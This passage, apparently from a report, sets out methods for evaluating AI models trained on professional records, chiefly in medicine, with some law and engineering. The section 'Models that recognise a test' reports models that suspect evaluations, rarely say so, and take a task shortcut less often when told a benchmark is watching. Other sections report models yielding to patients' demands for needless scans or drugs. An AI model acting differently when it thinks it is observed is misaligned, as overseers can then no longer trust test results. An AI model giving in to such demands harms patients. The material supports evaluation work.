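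| The patient with a head injury takes a blood thinner | Become more favourable to a scan | Ignoring a real risk |

A hint of a lawsuit can also add medical information to a case, so it has to be written carefully. If a patient threatens to sue over a missed fracture, the model also learns that a fracture was missed, which is a good reason to look more carefully. Mentioning a relative's profession can hint at a lawsuit without adding medical information. Evaluators should show the versions with and without the hint to different experts and keep only the pairs for which the experts' advice stays the same.

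The closest published test is in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), which adds misleading sentences to medical exam questions. One of them states that the attending team has often chosen a particular wrong answer to avoid malpractice risk. A model that switches to that answer may be practising defensively or just deferring to the team. To separate the two, evaluators would need one version that mentions only the malpractice risk and another that mentions only the team's choice.

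Models may defer to a clinician's mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated harmful next steps that a clinician had suggested, though less often when the prompt described the clinician as inexperienced or unsure. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), an instruction to ignore false context reduced the success rate of one kind of misleading text by 10 to 14 percentage points in three recent models, but the rate was still between 28.5% and 57.4%. A local error in an old chart note can therefore affect a model's answer even if the developers removed every such note from the training data.

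A model that has fully learned defensive practice can pass the lawsuit test, because if it already scans every patient with a bump on the head, mentioning a lawyer can't make it scan more. To find this habit, evaluators have to change a detail that should affect the decision. They can describe the same injury with a 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% risk of a brain bleed and see at what risk the model starts to order scans. If the profession's guideline sets the threshold at 10% and the model starts at 2%, it scans too readily, whatever the reason. *CLINIC* (2025) tests for excess caution in a similar way, by adding to a case a relevant risk factor whose removal should make the decision simpler.

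### Measuring the effect of a lawsuit hint

Suppose evaluators take 400 cases of head injury and run each one with and without the sentence about the patient's brother.

| | Scan with the hint | No scan with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without the hint | 140 | 20 |
| No scan without the hint | 48 | 192 |

The hint adds a scan in 48 cases and removes a scan in 20 others, so the number of cases with a scan rises from 160 to 188, or from 40% to 47%.

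To check whether this could be chance, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which the answer changed. If the hint made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely. The statistic is

(48 − 20)² / (48 + 20) = 784 / 68 = 11.5

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.5 or more less than once in 1,000 tests. The margin of error on the net shift is about 4 points, so the true shift is probably between 3 and 11 points.

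Using the same cases twice makes the test much more sensitive. If the evaluators had used 400 cases with the hint and 400 unrelated cases without it, the same scan rates would give a statistic of only about 4.0. With only 40 pairs, the same effect would show up as roughly five added scans and two removed. That gives a statistic of 1.3, and the evaluators might wrongly conclude that the model had no defensive habit.

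The 20 removed scans need an explanation, since a lawsuit hint should rarely make a physician less likely to scan. Models often answer the same question differently between runs, so the evaluators should also run the unaltered cases twice. If about 20 scans disappear and 20 others appear between identical runs, randomness explains the removals, and the hint caused the extra 28. If identical runs always agree, the hint caused the removals, and someone should read those 20 cases.

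Testing many details creates false alarms. If an evaluator tries ten independent changes that have no effect on the model, there is a 40% chance that at least one test statistic exceeds 3.84. It is better to decide in advance which changes to test and how large a shift would be unacceptable, then repeat any surprising result on new cases.

### When only the wording changes

In September 2026, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues published *Sense and Sensitivity*, the most thorough comparison of models with physicians on altered cases. They had ten physicians and five models decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient sound more emphatic or less certain. Before changing gender, they excluded cases in which it mattered medically.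 No physician saw two versions of the same case.

The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version. In the table, accuracy covers all the original cases, while the change covers only cases in which the physicians' majority advice did not change with the rewrite.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
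| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Qwen and Llama were about equally accurate on the original cases, but Qwen's accuracy fell almost four times as much as Llama's on the rewritten cases. A test on ordinary held-out records would not have shown this difference.

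One patient with stomach pain had eaten "something somewhat spicy" for lunch. The physicians saw no need for a test or referral, and all five models agreed. When the patient wrote "something possibly spicy" and hedged in a few other places, all five models recommended a test or referral, while the physicians' advice stayed the same. Hedging could also lead the models to recommend less care. A cancer patient reported a week of pain when swallowing. The physicians wanted a visit and a test or referral for both the original message and a slightly reworded one, but four of the five models recommended neither for the reworded message.

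Gourabathina and colleagues also separated *harm*, where the advice wrongly recommended or withheld care, from *overburden*, where it escalated care unnecessarily. Physicians had low rates of both. Most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the case often increased this overburden. But the models didn't all err towards caution. On visits and tests, DeepSeek often had high rates of both errors. On self-care, Qwen overburdened patients less than several other models but did more harm after some of the rewrites.

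The physicians looked steady partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer hadn't changed. The physicians' votes also set the correct answers. The models' losses in accuracy are therefore better evidence than the gap between models and physicians. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and today's models may be steadier.

MedGemma's answers changed least but were the least accurate. A model that sent every patient to a clinician would never change its answer, so it would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details. Evaluators therefore also need to test changes that should alter the answer.

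### When the patient insists

Physicians also order needless care because patients ask for it. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models do the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who kept asking for care that guidelines advise against, and 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, each played the emergency physician. The physician's instructions included the relevant guideline. Each conversation lasted ten exchanges, and three AI judges decided whether the physician had given in.

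| Request | All 19 models yielded | GPT-5 yielded |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan for a low-risk headache | 44.0% | 52% |
| Antibiotics for viral sinusitis | 37.9% | 0% |
| Opioids for new back pain | 27.2% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini refused in all 75 of their conversations, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. Newer and larger models did not consistently refuse more often. Success rates varied little with the patient's tactic, from 35.1% for asserting that the treatment was already settled to 39.3% for citing supposed research. Two physicians who read 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the AI judges on which models had given in (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936).

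GPT-5's results show why evaluators should test each kind of decision separately. It ordered about half of the needless scans, even though its overall rate of 17.3% looks fairly low. An organisation that tested only opioid requests would have found nothing wrong.

Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist opioids more than scans because the dangers of opioids are vivid, while the harm from a needless scan is spread out and delayed. Models that had absorbed defensive practice from physicians would show the same pattern, since an extra scan usually protects a physician from blame and an opioid prescription can invite it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

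The test also had no patient who asked once and accepted the answer. Without that comparison, the 44.0% doesn't measure the effect of insistence, because some models might have ordered the scan anyway. The averages also depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. To use this test on a model trained from records, evaluators should pair each insistent patient with one who has the same symptoms but accepts the first answer, then compare the two sets of decisions with McNemar's test.

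### Whether excess caution comes from the records

If a model recommends too much care, developers need to know whether the experts' records caused it. The model may already have had this tendency before training on the records. Developers of general models train them to avoid dangerous answers, and a missed emergency may look more dangerous than a needless referral.

Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, blame this safety training. They asked three free chatbots 40 questions each about European guidelines on high blood pressure, and 97 of the 120 answers were correct. The mistakes tended towards aggressive treatment. For a pregnant woman with very high blood pressure, for example, the models recommended urgent hospital admission, while under the guideline doctors need only consider it.

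This is weak evidence about the cause. The researchers didn't compare models with different safety training, and a single physician graded the answers. They list one ChatGPT-5.2 answer as too aggressive even though it advised the patient to try lifestyle changes before drugs, as the guideline recommends. The models could also have learned their caution from medical writing, including writing by physicians who practised defensively.

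A chatbot's inability to examine the patient can't explain the needless escalation in *Sense and Sensitivity*, because the physicians there read the same text as the models. It may still justify more caution when a chatbot is in actual use.

A developer can settle the question for its own model by testing it on the same cases before and after training it on the records. If the records come from groups of patients with different rights to sue, the developer can also train a separate copy on each group's records.

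| Model | Scans in low-risk cases | Net shift after a lawsuit hint |
|---|---|---|
| General model before training | 30% | 1 point |
| Trained on patients who could sue | 42% | 7 points |
| Trained on similar patients who could not sue | 31% | 1 point |

These results would clearly indicate that the model learned to order unnecessary scans from the records. But if the general model already ordered scans in 42% of low-risk cases, removing defensive examples from the archive would do little, and the developer would need to train the model on examples where not ordering a scan was justified. None of the studies above made this comparison.

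### Consistency checks in law and engineering

In law, checking a model's decisions for consistency goes back at least to 2023, when Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr published *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They looked for contradictions in decisions whose correct answers were hard to verify. In one case, an AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. This is an error whether or not the defendant deserved bail, because a worse record isn't a reason to grant it. The models they tested are now far out of date, but the method still works.

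Evaluators could test a model trained on a law firm's files by asking whether a clause is enforceable, first on behalf of the buyer and then on behalf of the seller. The model should give the two sides different advice on what to do next but the same view of the law. A model trained mostly on one-sided briefs may fail this test. Evaluators could also change the governing law of a government bond from New York law to the borrower's own law. The model should then rate the "payment" wording that cost Argentina so much as a smaller risk.

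To test for defensive drafting, evaluators can add to a case that the client once sued another law firm, then count the caveats in the letters the model writes with and without that fact. If the average rises from four to six and the extra two don't concern anything in the client's file, the model probably added them to protect the lawyer.

In engineering, physics often predicts how much an answer should change when a case is altered. The sag of a simple, evenly loaded beam grows with the fourth power of its span, and the permitted sag grows in proportion to the span, so the stiffness the beam needs grows with the cube of the span. If sag limits the design and evaluators lengthen the beam from 8 to 9 metres with the same load per metre, the minimum stiffness rises by a factor of (9/8)³, or about 1.42. A model that keeps the same beam is either repeating its usual choice or had already specified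 one that was much too large. Evaluators can tell which by comparing the beam's stiffness with the minimum for the 8-metre span.

The model should specify the same beam when evaluators add that the owner has sued a previous engineer, or change the firm's name on the drawing. If it specifies heavier steel when the lawsuit is mentioned, it has a habit of designing defensively, even if every design passes the building code. Nobody appears to have published a study like *Sense and Sensitivity* for contracts or structural designs, in which professionals and models answer the same altered cases.

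### Models that recognise a test

An altered-case test is informative only if the model would give the same answers in ordinary use. Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines such models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

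Models' answers don't always show when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model took a case as real just because its answer doesn't mention a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December article, concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening.

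A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its safety audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

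*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved the results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

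In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an informal experiment that gave a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from one task. They may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line specified what the benchmark measured.

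None of these experiments involved clinical or legal cases, but they suggest a weakness in the lawsuit hint. A stray sentence about a malpractice lawyer may lead a model to guess that it is being tested for defensive medicine. It might then skip the extra scan in the test but order it for real patients.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by altering real notes instead of inventing cases, and by putting the new detail where clinicians normally record such things. They should compare "her brother is a malpractice lawyer" with "her brother is a teacher", rather than with a note that doesn't mention a brother, so that both versions contain an equally odd detail. They can also run the cases a third time with a line stating that the test measures defensive scanning. If the 7-point shift disappears, the model can suppress the habit when told what the test measures, and the shift in ordinary use may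 be larger than 7 points. The organisation should then compare the model's everyday answers for patients who mentioned a lawyer with its answers for similar patients who didn't.

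## Testing the model against outcomes and in supervised use

An altered-case test can show that a model orders more scans when a case mentions a lawyer, but not whether its advice helps patients. Outcomes can provide evidence of that without anyone comparing answers. If a patient the model would have sent home turns out to have a brain bleed, that counts against the model even if every physician would have agreed with it.

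Archives contain many outcomes, so evaluators can test the model against them before it affects any patients. But these outcomes resulted from the experts' decisions rather than the model's.

### Results that nobody has

The main obstacle to testing a model against outcomes is selective labels. For example, a hospital learns the result of a test only if a physician ordered it. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

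Suppose physicians tested 400 of 1,000 patients for a blocked heart artery and 60 tested positive, a yield of 15%. A model would have selected 500 of the same 1,000 patients for testing.

| | Patients | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians tested, and the model would too | 300 | 50 |
| Physicians tested, but the model would not | 100 | 10 |
| Physicians did not test, but the model would | 200 | Unknown |
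| Neither | 400 | Unknown |

The model's yield would be 10% (50/500) if none of the 200 untested patients had a blocked artery, and 50% (250/500) if all of them did. It would match the physicians' 15% if 25 of them did. The records therefore can't show whether the model chooses patients better than the physicians did.

Using only the patients with results gives the model a yield of 50/300, or 16.7%, which is correct only if the untested patients were just as likely to be ill. A physician may have skipped the test because the pain came from a bruised rib, without writing that down. If only 5% of the untested patients had a blocked artery, the model's yield would be 12%, which is worse than the physicians'. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the general problem. It gives a range for the model's performance when the decision maker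 saw more than the record contains, and a single figure only under stronger assumptions.

Evaluators can narrow the range by following the untested patients, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did when they counted later heart problems. Evaluators can also use differences in how readily experts test, if the hospital assigns patients almost at random. Suppose the team that tests most readily saw 100 of the patients whom the model would test. If it tested 90 of them and found 13 blocked arteries, the model's yield is between 13% and 23%, a much narrower range than 10% to 50%.

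Some outcomes can never be observed. After a cardiac arrest, physicians may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. A model that predicts death for the same patients will look accurate even if some of them could have lived. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened if life support had continued. These judgments may be the best available evidence, but using them brings back the reliance on expert opinion that testing against outcomes was supposed to avoid.

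### Reweighting past cases

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how patients would have fared under the model's decisions by using records of patients whom experts treated. A past case counts for more if the model would probably have made the expert's decision, and for less if it probably wouldn't have. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

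estimated result = (1/N) × sum of (w × R) over all N patients

R is the patient's outcome. The weight w is the product, over all the decisions in the patient's care, of

(model's probability of the expert's decision) / (experts' probability of that decision)

Suppose physicians gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the model would give it to 80% of them.

| | Patients | Survivors | Weight |
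|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20 | 15 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 |
| No drug | 80 | 56 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |

The estimate is (4 × 15 + 0.25 × 56)/100, or 74% survival, compared with the 71% who survived under the physicians.

Most of that estimate rests on the 20 patients who got the drug. The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left after weighting:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 100² / 325 = 31

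The 100 patients therefore give an effective sample size of about 31. If each patient's care involves a series of such decisions, the weights multiply, and the effective sample size falls below 10 after two decisions and to about 3 after three.

Hidden differences between patients are a separate problem, which more data can't fix. Perhaps the physicians gave the drug only to patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, but didn't record how strong they looked. The drug's 75% survival rate would then partly reflect the patients' strength. A model that gave the drug to frail patients might kill some of them, and the model's estimated survival rate would still be 74%.

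### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Physicians repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, researchers in London and Massachusetts published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive care records which doses were associated with survival. Using off-policy evaluation, they estimated that its choices would lead to better outcomes than the physicians' choices.

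Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already shown how fragile such estimates are. They trained a similar system on sepsis records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments the system recommended throughout their stay. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing the physicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

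The policy that scored best with one of the estimators was never to give fluid or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whose physicians had thought they needed neither, and most of them were going to survive anyway.

Jeter and colleagues raised the same objection to the AI Clinician in 2019, reporting that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the physicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients, but argued that this didn't affect their own system, which recommended more vasopressors than physicians gave. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model with a much smaller group of patients, so its failures weren't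 evidence against the original.

These are fair replies to the charge that the AI Clinician simply favoured doing nothing, but they don't show that its own estimate was reliable. Komorowski and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 750 types and noted that physicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time for 513 of them. But if choices were independent, one that physicians make 5% of the time would occur three times in a row in only 1 of 8,000 patients. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

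### Off-policy evaluation in 2026

Eight years later, language models have the same problem. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate physicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A second model, trained on whether patients survived, then picked the most promising of eight suggestions. The researchers restricted the language model's output to two digits, one for each treatment, because off-policy evaluation needs the exact probability of every possible decision, which free text doesn't directly provide.

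On 500 held-out patients, the system scored 0.881 and the physicians 0.667, on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300, but the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. A policy of choosing treatments at random scored −1.498, lower than the worst possible outcome. If we ignore a small discount for time, the scores would mean that deaths fell from about 17% to 6%, an implausibly large effect for advice about two treatments. Pei and colleagues caution against reading the scores as changes in mortality and call for a prospective trial.

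A second estimate, made by predicting outcomes from the records without using weights, also favoured the system. This adds less support than an independent estimate would, because the first estimate relied partly on the same predictions. At another hospital, the estimated difference was 0.058, but the true difference could have been zero.

A simple network that only imitated the physicians had an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500, which may be the most important figure for anyone training on expert records. Small differences between its probabilities and the physicians' multiplied over each patient's stay. Imitating experts closely therefore doesn't guarantee that past outcomes can be used to evaluate a model.

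A large archive doesn't remove the problem of hidden differences either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained systems to choose drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on how disabled the patients were three months later. One system seemed to beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for hidden causes. Rhee then replaced each outcome with the difference between the patient's actual outcome and the one predicted from their condition on arrival. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

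For example, suppose a severely ill patient was expected to end up with a disability score of 4 (lower is better) but reached 3, while a mildly ill patient was expected to reach 1 and did. The raw outcomes make the second patient's treatment look better, but only the first patient did better than expected. Rhee's adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by his estimate. But even the original advantage was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

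Rhee proposes six checks, which he developed on this one registry and has yet to test elsewhere:

1. Estimate the results with a separately fitted model. The trained systems' own predictions were 5 to 131 times higher.
2. Don't rely on weighting if the effective sample size is below 10% of the patients. In this registry it was 0.21%.
3. Calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result.
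4. Remove the effect of the patient's initial condition from the outcome.
5. Repeat the comparison with a simpler statistical method.
6. See whether the result holds in different groups of patients.

Evaluators should also score a policy that is obviously bad, such as never treating anyone. If that policy scores well, they can't trust their own model's score. Off-policy evaluation is most useful for a single decision on which physicians often differed, such as whether to order a particular test, and least useful for long courses of treatment.

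### Why outcomes are weaker evidence in law

Yang and colleagues rejected case outcomes as a measure of a brief's quality because the facts, the law and the judge's preferences also affect the result. Lawyers can win a strong case with a weak brief or lose a hopeless case with an excellent one.

Ranking lawyers by win rate can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a good brief raises the chance of winning from 80% to 90% in strong cases, and from 10% to 20% in weak ones. If a firm gives most of its weak cases to its best lawyers, they can win less often than their colleagues despite writing better briefs.

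| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Total wins out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who write good briefs | 18 wins out of 20 | 16 wins out of 80 | 34 |
| Lawyers who write poor briefs | 64 wins out of 80 | 2 wins out of 20 | 66 |

A model that learned from the winning briefs would mostly imitate the poor ones. Comparing cases of similar strength would solve this, but an expert has to judge each case's strength, preferably without knowing who won.

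Many legal outcomes also arrive late or not at all. Lawyers copied the *pari passu* clause for over a century before a court's reading of it cost Argentina billions. A client who settles never finds out what a judge would have decided, which is another case of selective labels.

### Why outcomes are weaker evidence in engineering

Structures rarely fail, so an evaluator can wait years and learn almost nothing about how safe a model's designs are. If a model has designed 300 beams and none has failed, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since 300 beams with that rate would all survive 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). When there are no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 beams will fail would take about 30,000 beams with no failures, all old enough for a fault to have appeared.

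Safety margins also hide mistakes. If a model underestimates the load on a floor by 20%, the margin in the building code may keep the floor from failing for the life of the building. If evaluators count only failures, an oversized beam always scores at least as well as an efficient one.

Engineers can use more frequent events instead, such as corrections by the checking engineer or change orders traced to a design error. Software teams can see outcomes sooner because faulty code often fails within days.

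### Running the model silently

Because past outcomes leave many questions unanswered, the next step is to try the model on current work. In *silent running*, the model answers live cases, but the people handling them don't see its answers. Evaluators store each answer before anyone knows how the case will end. The model can't have memorised these cases, and it has to work with the incomplete information available at the time.

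In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for a related study in Rwanda. They will record and transcribe community health workers' consultations to find out whether language models could help with referrals and treatment plans.

Silent running, in which the model's advice is recorded but not shown to clinicians, is safe for patients. It still leaves the problem of selective labels, because nobody carries out a test that only the model recommends, so the result is never known. Silent running also can't show how people will react to the model's advice.

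Evaluators can show experts a model's advice after the experts have made up their own minds. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, did this with a German tumour board, a group of specialists that meets to recommend treatment for cancer patients. The board discussed 17 patients as usual, without knowing in advance which cases the models had processed. After each decision, it read recommendations from two small models running on an ordinary laptop and could change its decision.

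The board changed its plan for only one of the 17 patients, adding an examination after one model flagged a second abnormality that a scan had shown and nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from near 0% to 29%.

| | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same first choice of treatment as the board | 6 of 17 patients | 7 of 17 patients |
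| Median rating for medical adequacy, out of 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ratings that flagged a possible hazard to the patient | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |

Board members gave one model a higher median rating but also more often considered it hazardous, so an average rating can't replace asking about harm. In some cases, the models mistook a surgical biopsy for an operation to remove the whole tumour, or overlooked earlier radiotherapy. Larger models would probably do better. The ethics committee of the state medical association had required the board to decide before seeing the models' advice. This protected patients, but the board might have been more easily swayed if it had seen the advice first.

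### Reviewing answers one at a time

Experts can also review a model's answers one by one after clinicians have used them. The largest example here comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could click a button in the patient's record to ask GPT-4o for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024.

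Reviewers rated the advice as fully or mostly agreeing with local guidelines in 1,455 cases (99%), but 115 answers (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Only 14 answers disagreed with the guidelines, so a check against guidelines alone would have missed at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers.

Some errors came from local circumstances. The model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It also interpreted "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The model had not been trained on the clinics' own records. Such training might prevent these mistakes.

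Clinicians' final notes reflected 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), while clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their own notes. The 58% probably overstates the model's influence. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found many in which the model's output supported a mistake that was already in the clinician's note. In those cases, the clinician may have changed nothing, and the mistake would have reached the final note without the model.

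The reviewers' judgments also varied, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 most serious cases. Follow-up found no harmed patients, but the physicians were mostly judging the notes, which may differ from what happened during the visit.

### Extending authority in stages

If the earlier checks go well, an organisation can give the model authority gradually. At first, an expert approves every answer before anyone acts on it. The model then handles routine cases alone while experts review a sample, and it takes on more difficult cases only if the error rate stays low. The 3/n rule gives the minimum number of cases to review at each stage. For example, an organisation that wants fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 prescriptions needs to review about 3,000 prescriptions without finding a serious error before it moves on.

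Reviewing a small random sample isn't enough to catch rare errors. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a month and makes 10 serious errors. Experts who review a random 5% of cases have a 60% chance of seeing none of those errors. They should review more of the cases where an error would be most dangerous. Reviewers can also start to approve answers as a formality, as with the AI-drafted notes that physicians signed without changing a word. An organisation can test for this by occasionally adding a faulty answer to the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching a patient.

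Utah is the first American state to let an AI chatbot, made by Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). State and federal laws don't normally allow this, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted.

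To judge the pilot, outsiders need to know how many requests the chatbot received that a doctor should refuse, and how many of those it identified. A doctor should refuse, for example, when a patient on a blood pressure drug now has failing kidneys. A count of successful renewals wouldn't settle the dispute, because most renewals are routine and a program that approved every request would also get most of them right.

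### Randomised trials

Only a randomised trial can show with much confidence that a model changes outcomes, because chance decides who gets the model's help. In 2025, the same group of Kenyan clinics ran one with a newer version of their tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would also apply that knowledge to the next patient.

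| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, though it makes a large increase in failures unlikely.

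Clinicians with AI did write better notes. Their odds were 74% higher for recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher for recording an appropriate treatment plan. An evaluator who looked only at the notes would have called the tool a clear success. Better care may have had effects too small for this trial to detect, or the tool may have improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did.

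Small effects require very large trials to detect. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

A trial like this also measures the clinician and the model together. When the tool raised its most serious kind of alert, clinicians fully followed its advice in only 19.5% of the cases that experts reviewed. Advice may also affect a decision when the clinician doesn't follow it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) therefore separates plans that the AI mentioned from plans with neighbouring doses and from all other plans. A trial's result may not hold if clinicians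 later trust the tool more, or if the organisation lets it act alone.

Law firms and engineering offices can run trials too, but they need to measure something that happens more often than lost cases or collapsed buildings. A firm could randomly choose which associates work with the model, then have senior lawyers compare the finished work without knowing which associates used it. A few hundred comparisons would be enough to detect a substantial difference in quality.

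### What each check can detect

No single check covers everything, and the cheap ones can rule out a bad model before anyone pays for a trial.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out records | A model that hasn't learned the experts' practice | Mistakes that the model shares with the experts |
| Altered-case tests | Defensive habits, and facts that the model ignores | Habits that affect both versions equally, and behaviour that changes during a test |
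| Blind expert comparisons | Answers that experts consider worse | Mistakes that most of the experts share |
| Past outcomes | Harm in cases where the expert acted as the model would | Results of actions that the expert didn't take |
| Off-policy evaluation | Large differences in a single, common decision | Long courses of treatment, and reasons that aren't in the record |
| Silent running | Failures on current, incomplete cases | How people respond to the advice |
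| Expert review of single answers | Harmful advice, including advice that fits a guideline | Errors that aren't visible in the notes |
| Authority in stages | Fairly common errors in real use, while experts can still correct them | Rare errors, and approvals that nobody thought about |
| Randomised trial | Whether the model changes outcomes when people use it | Rare harms, and effects in other settings |
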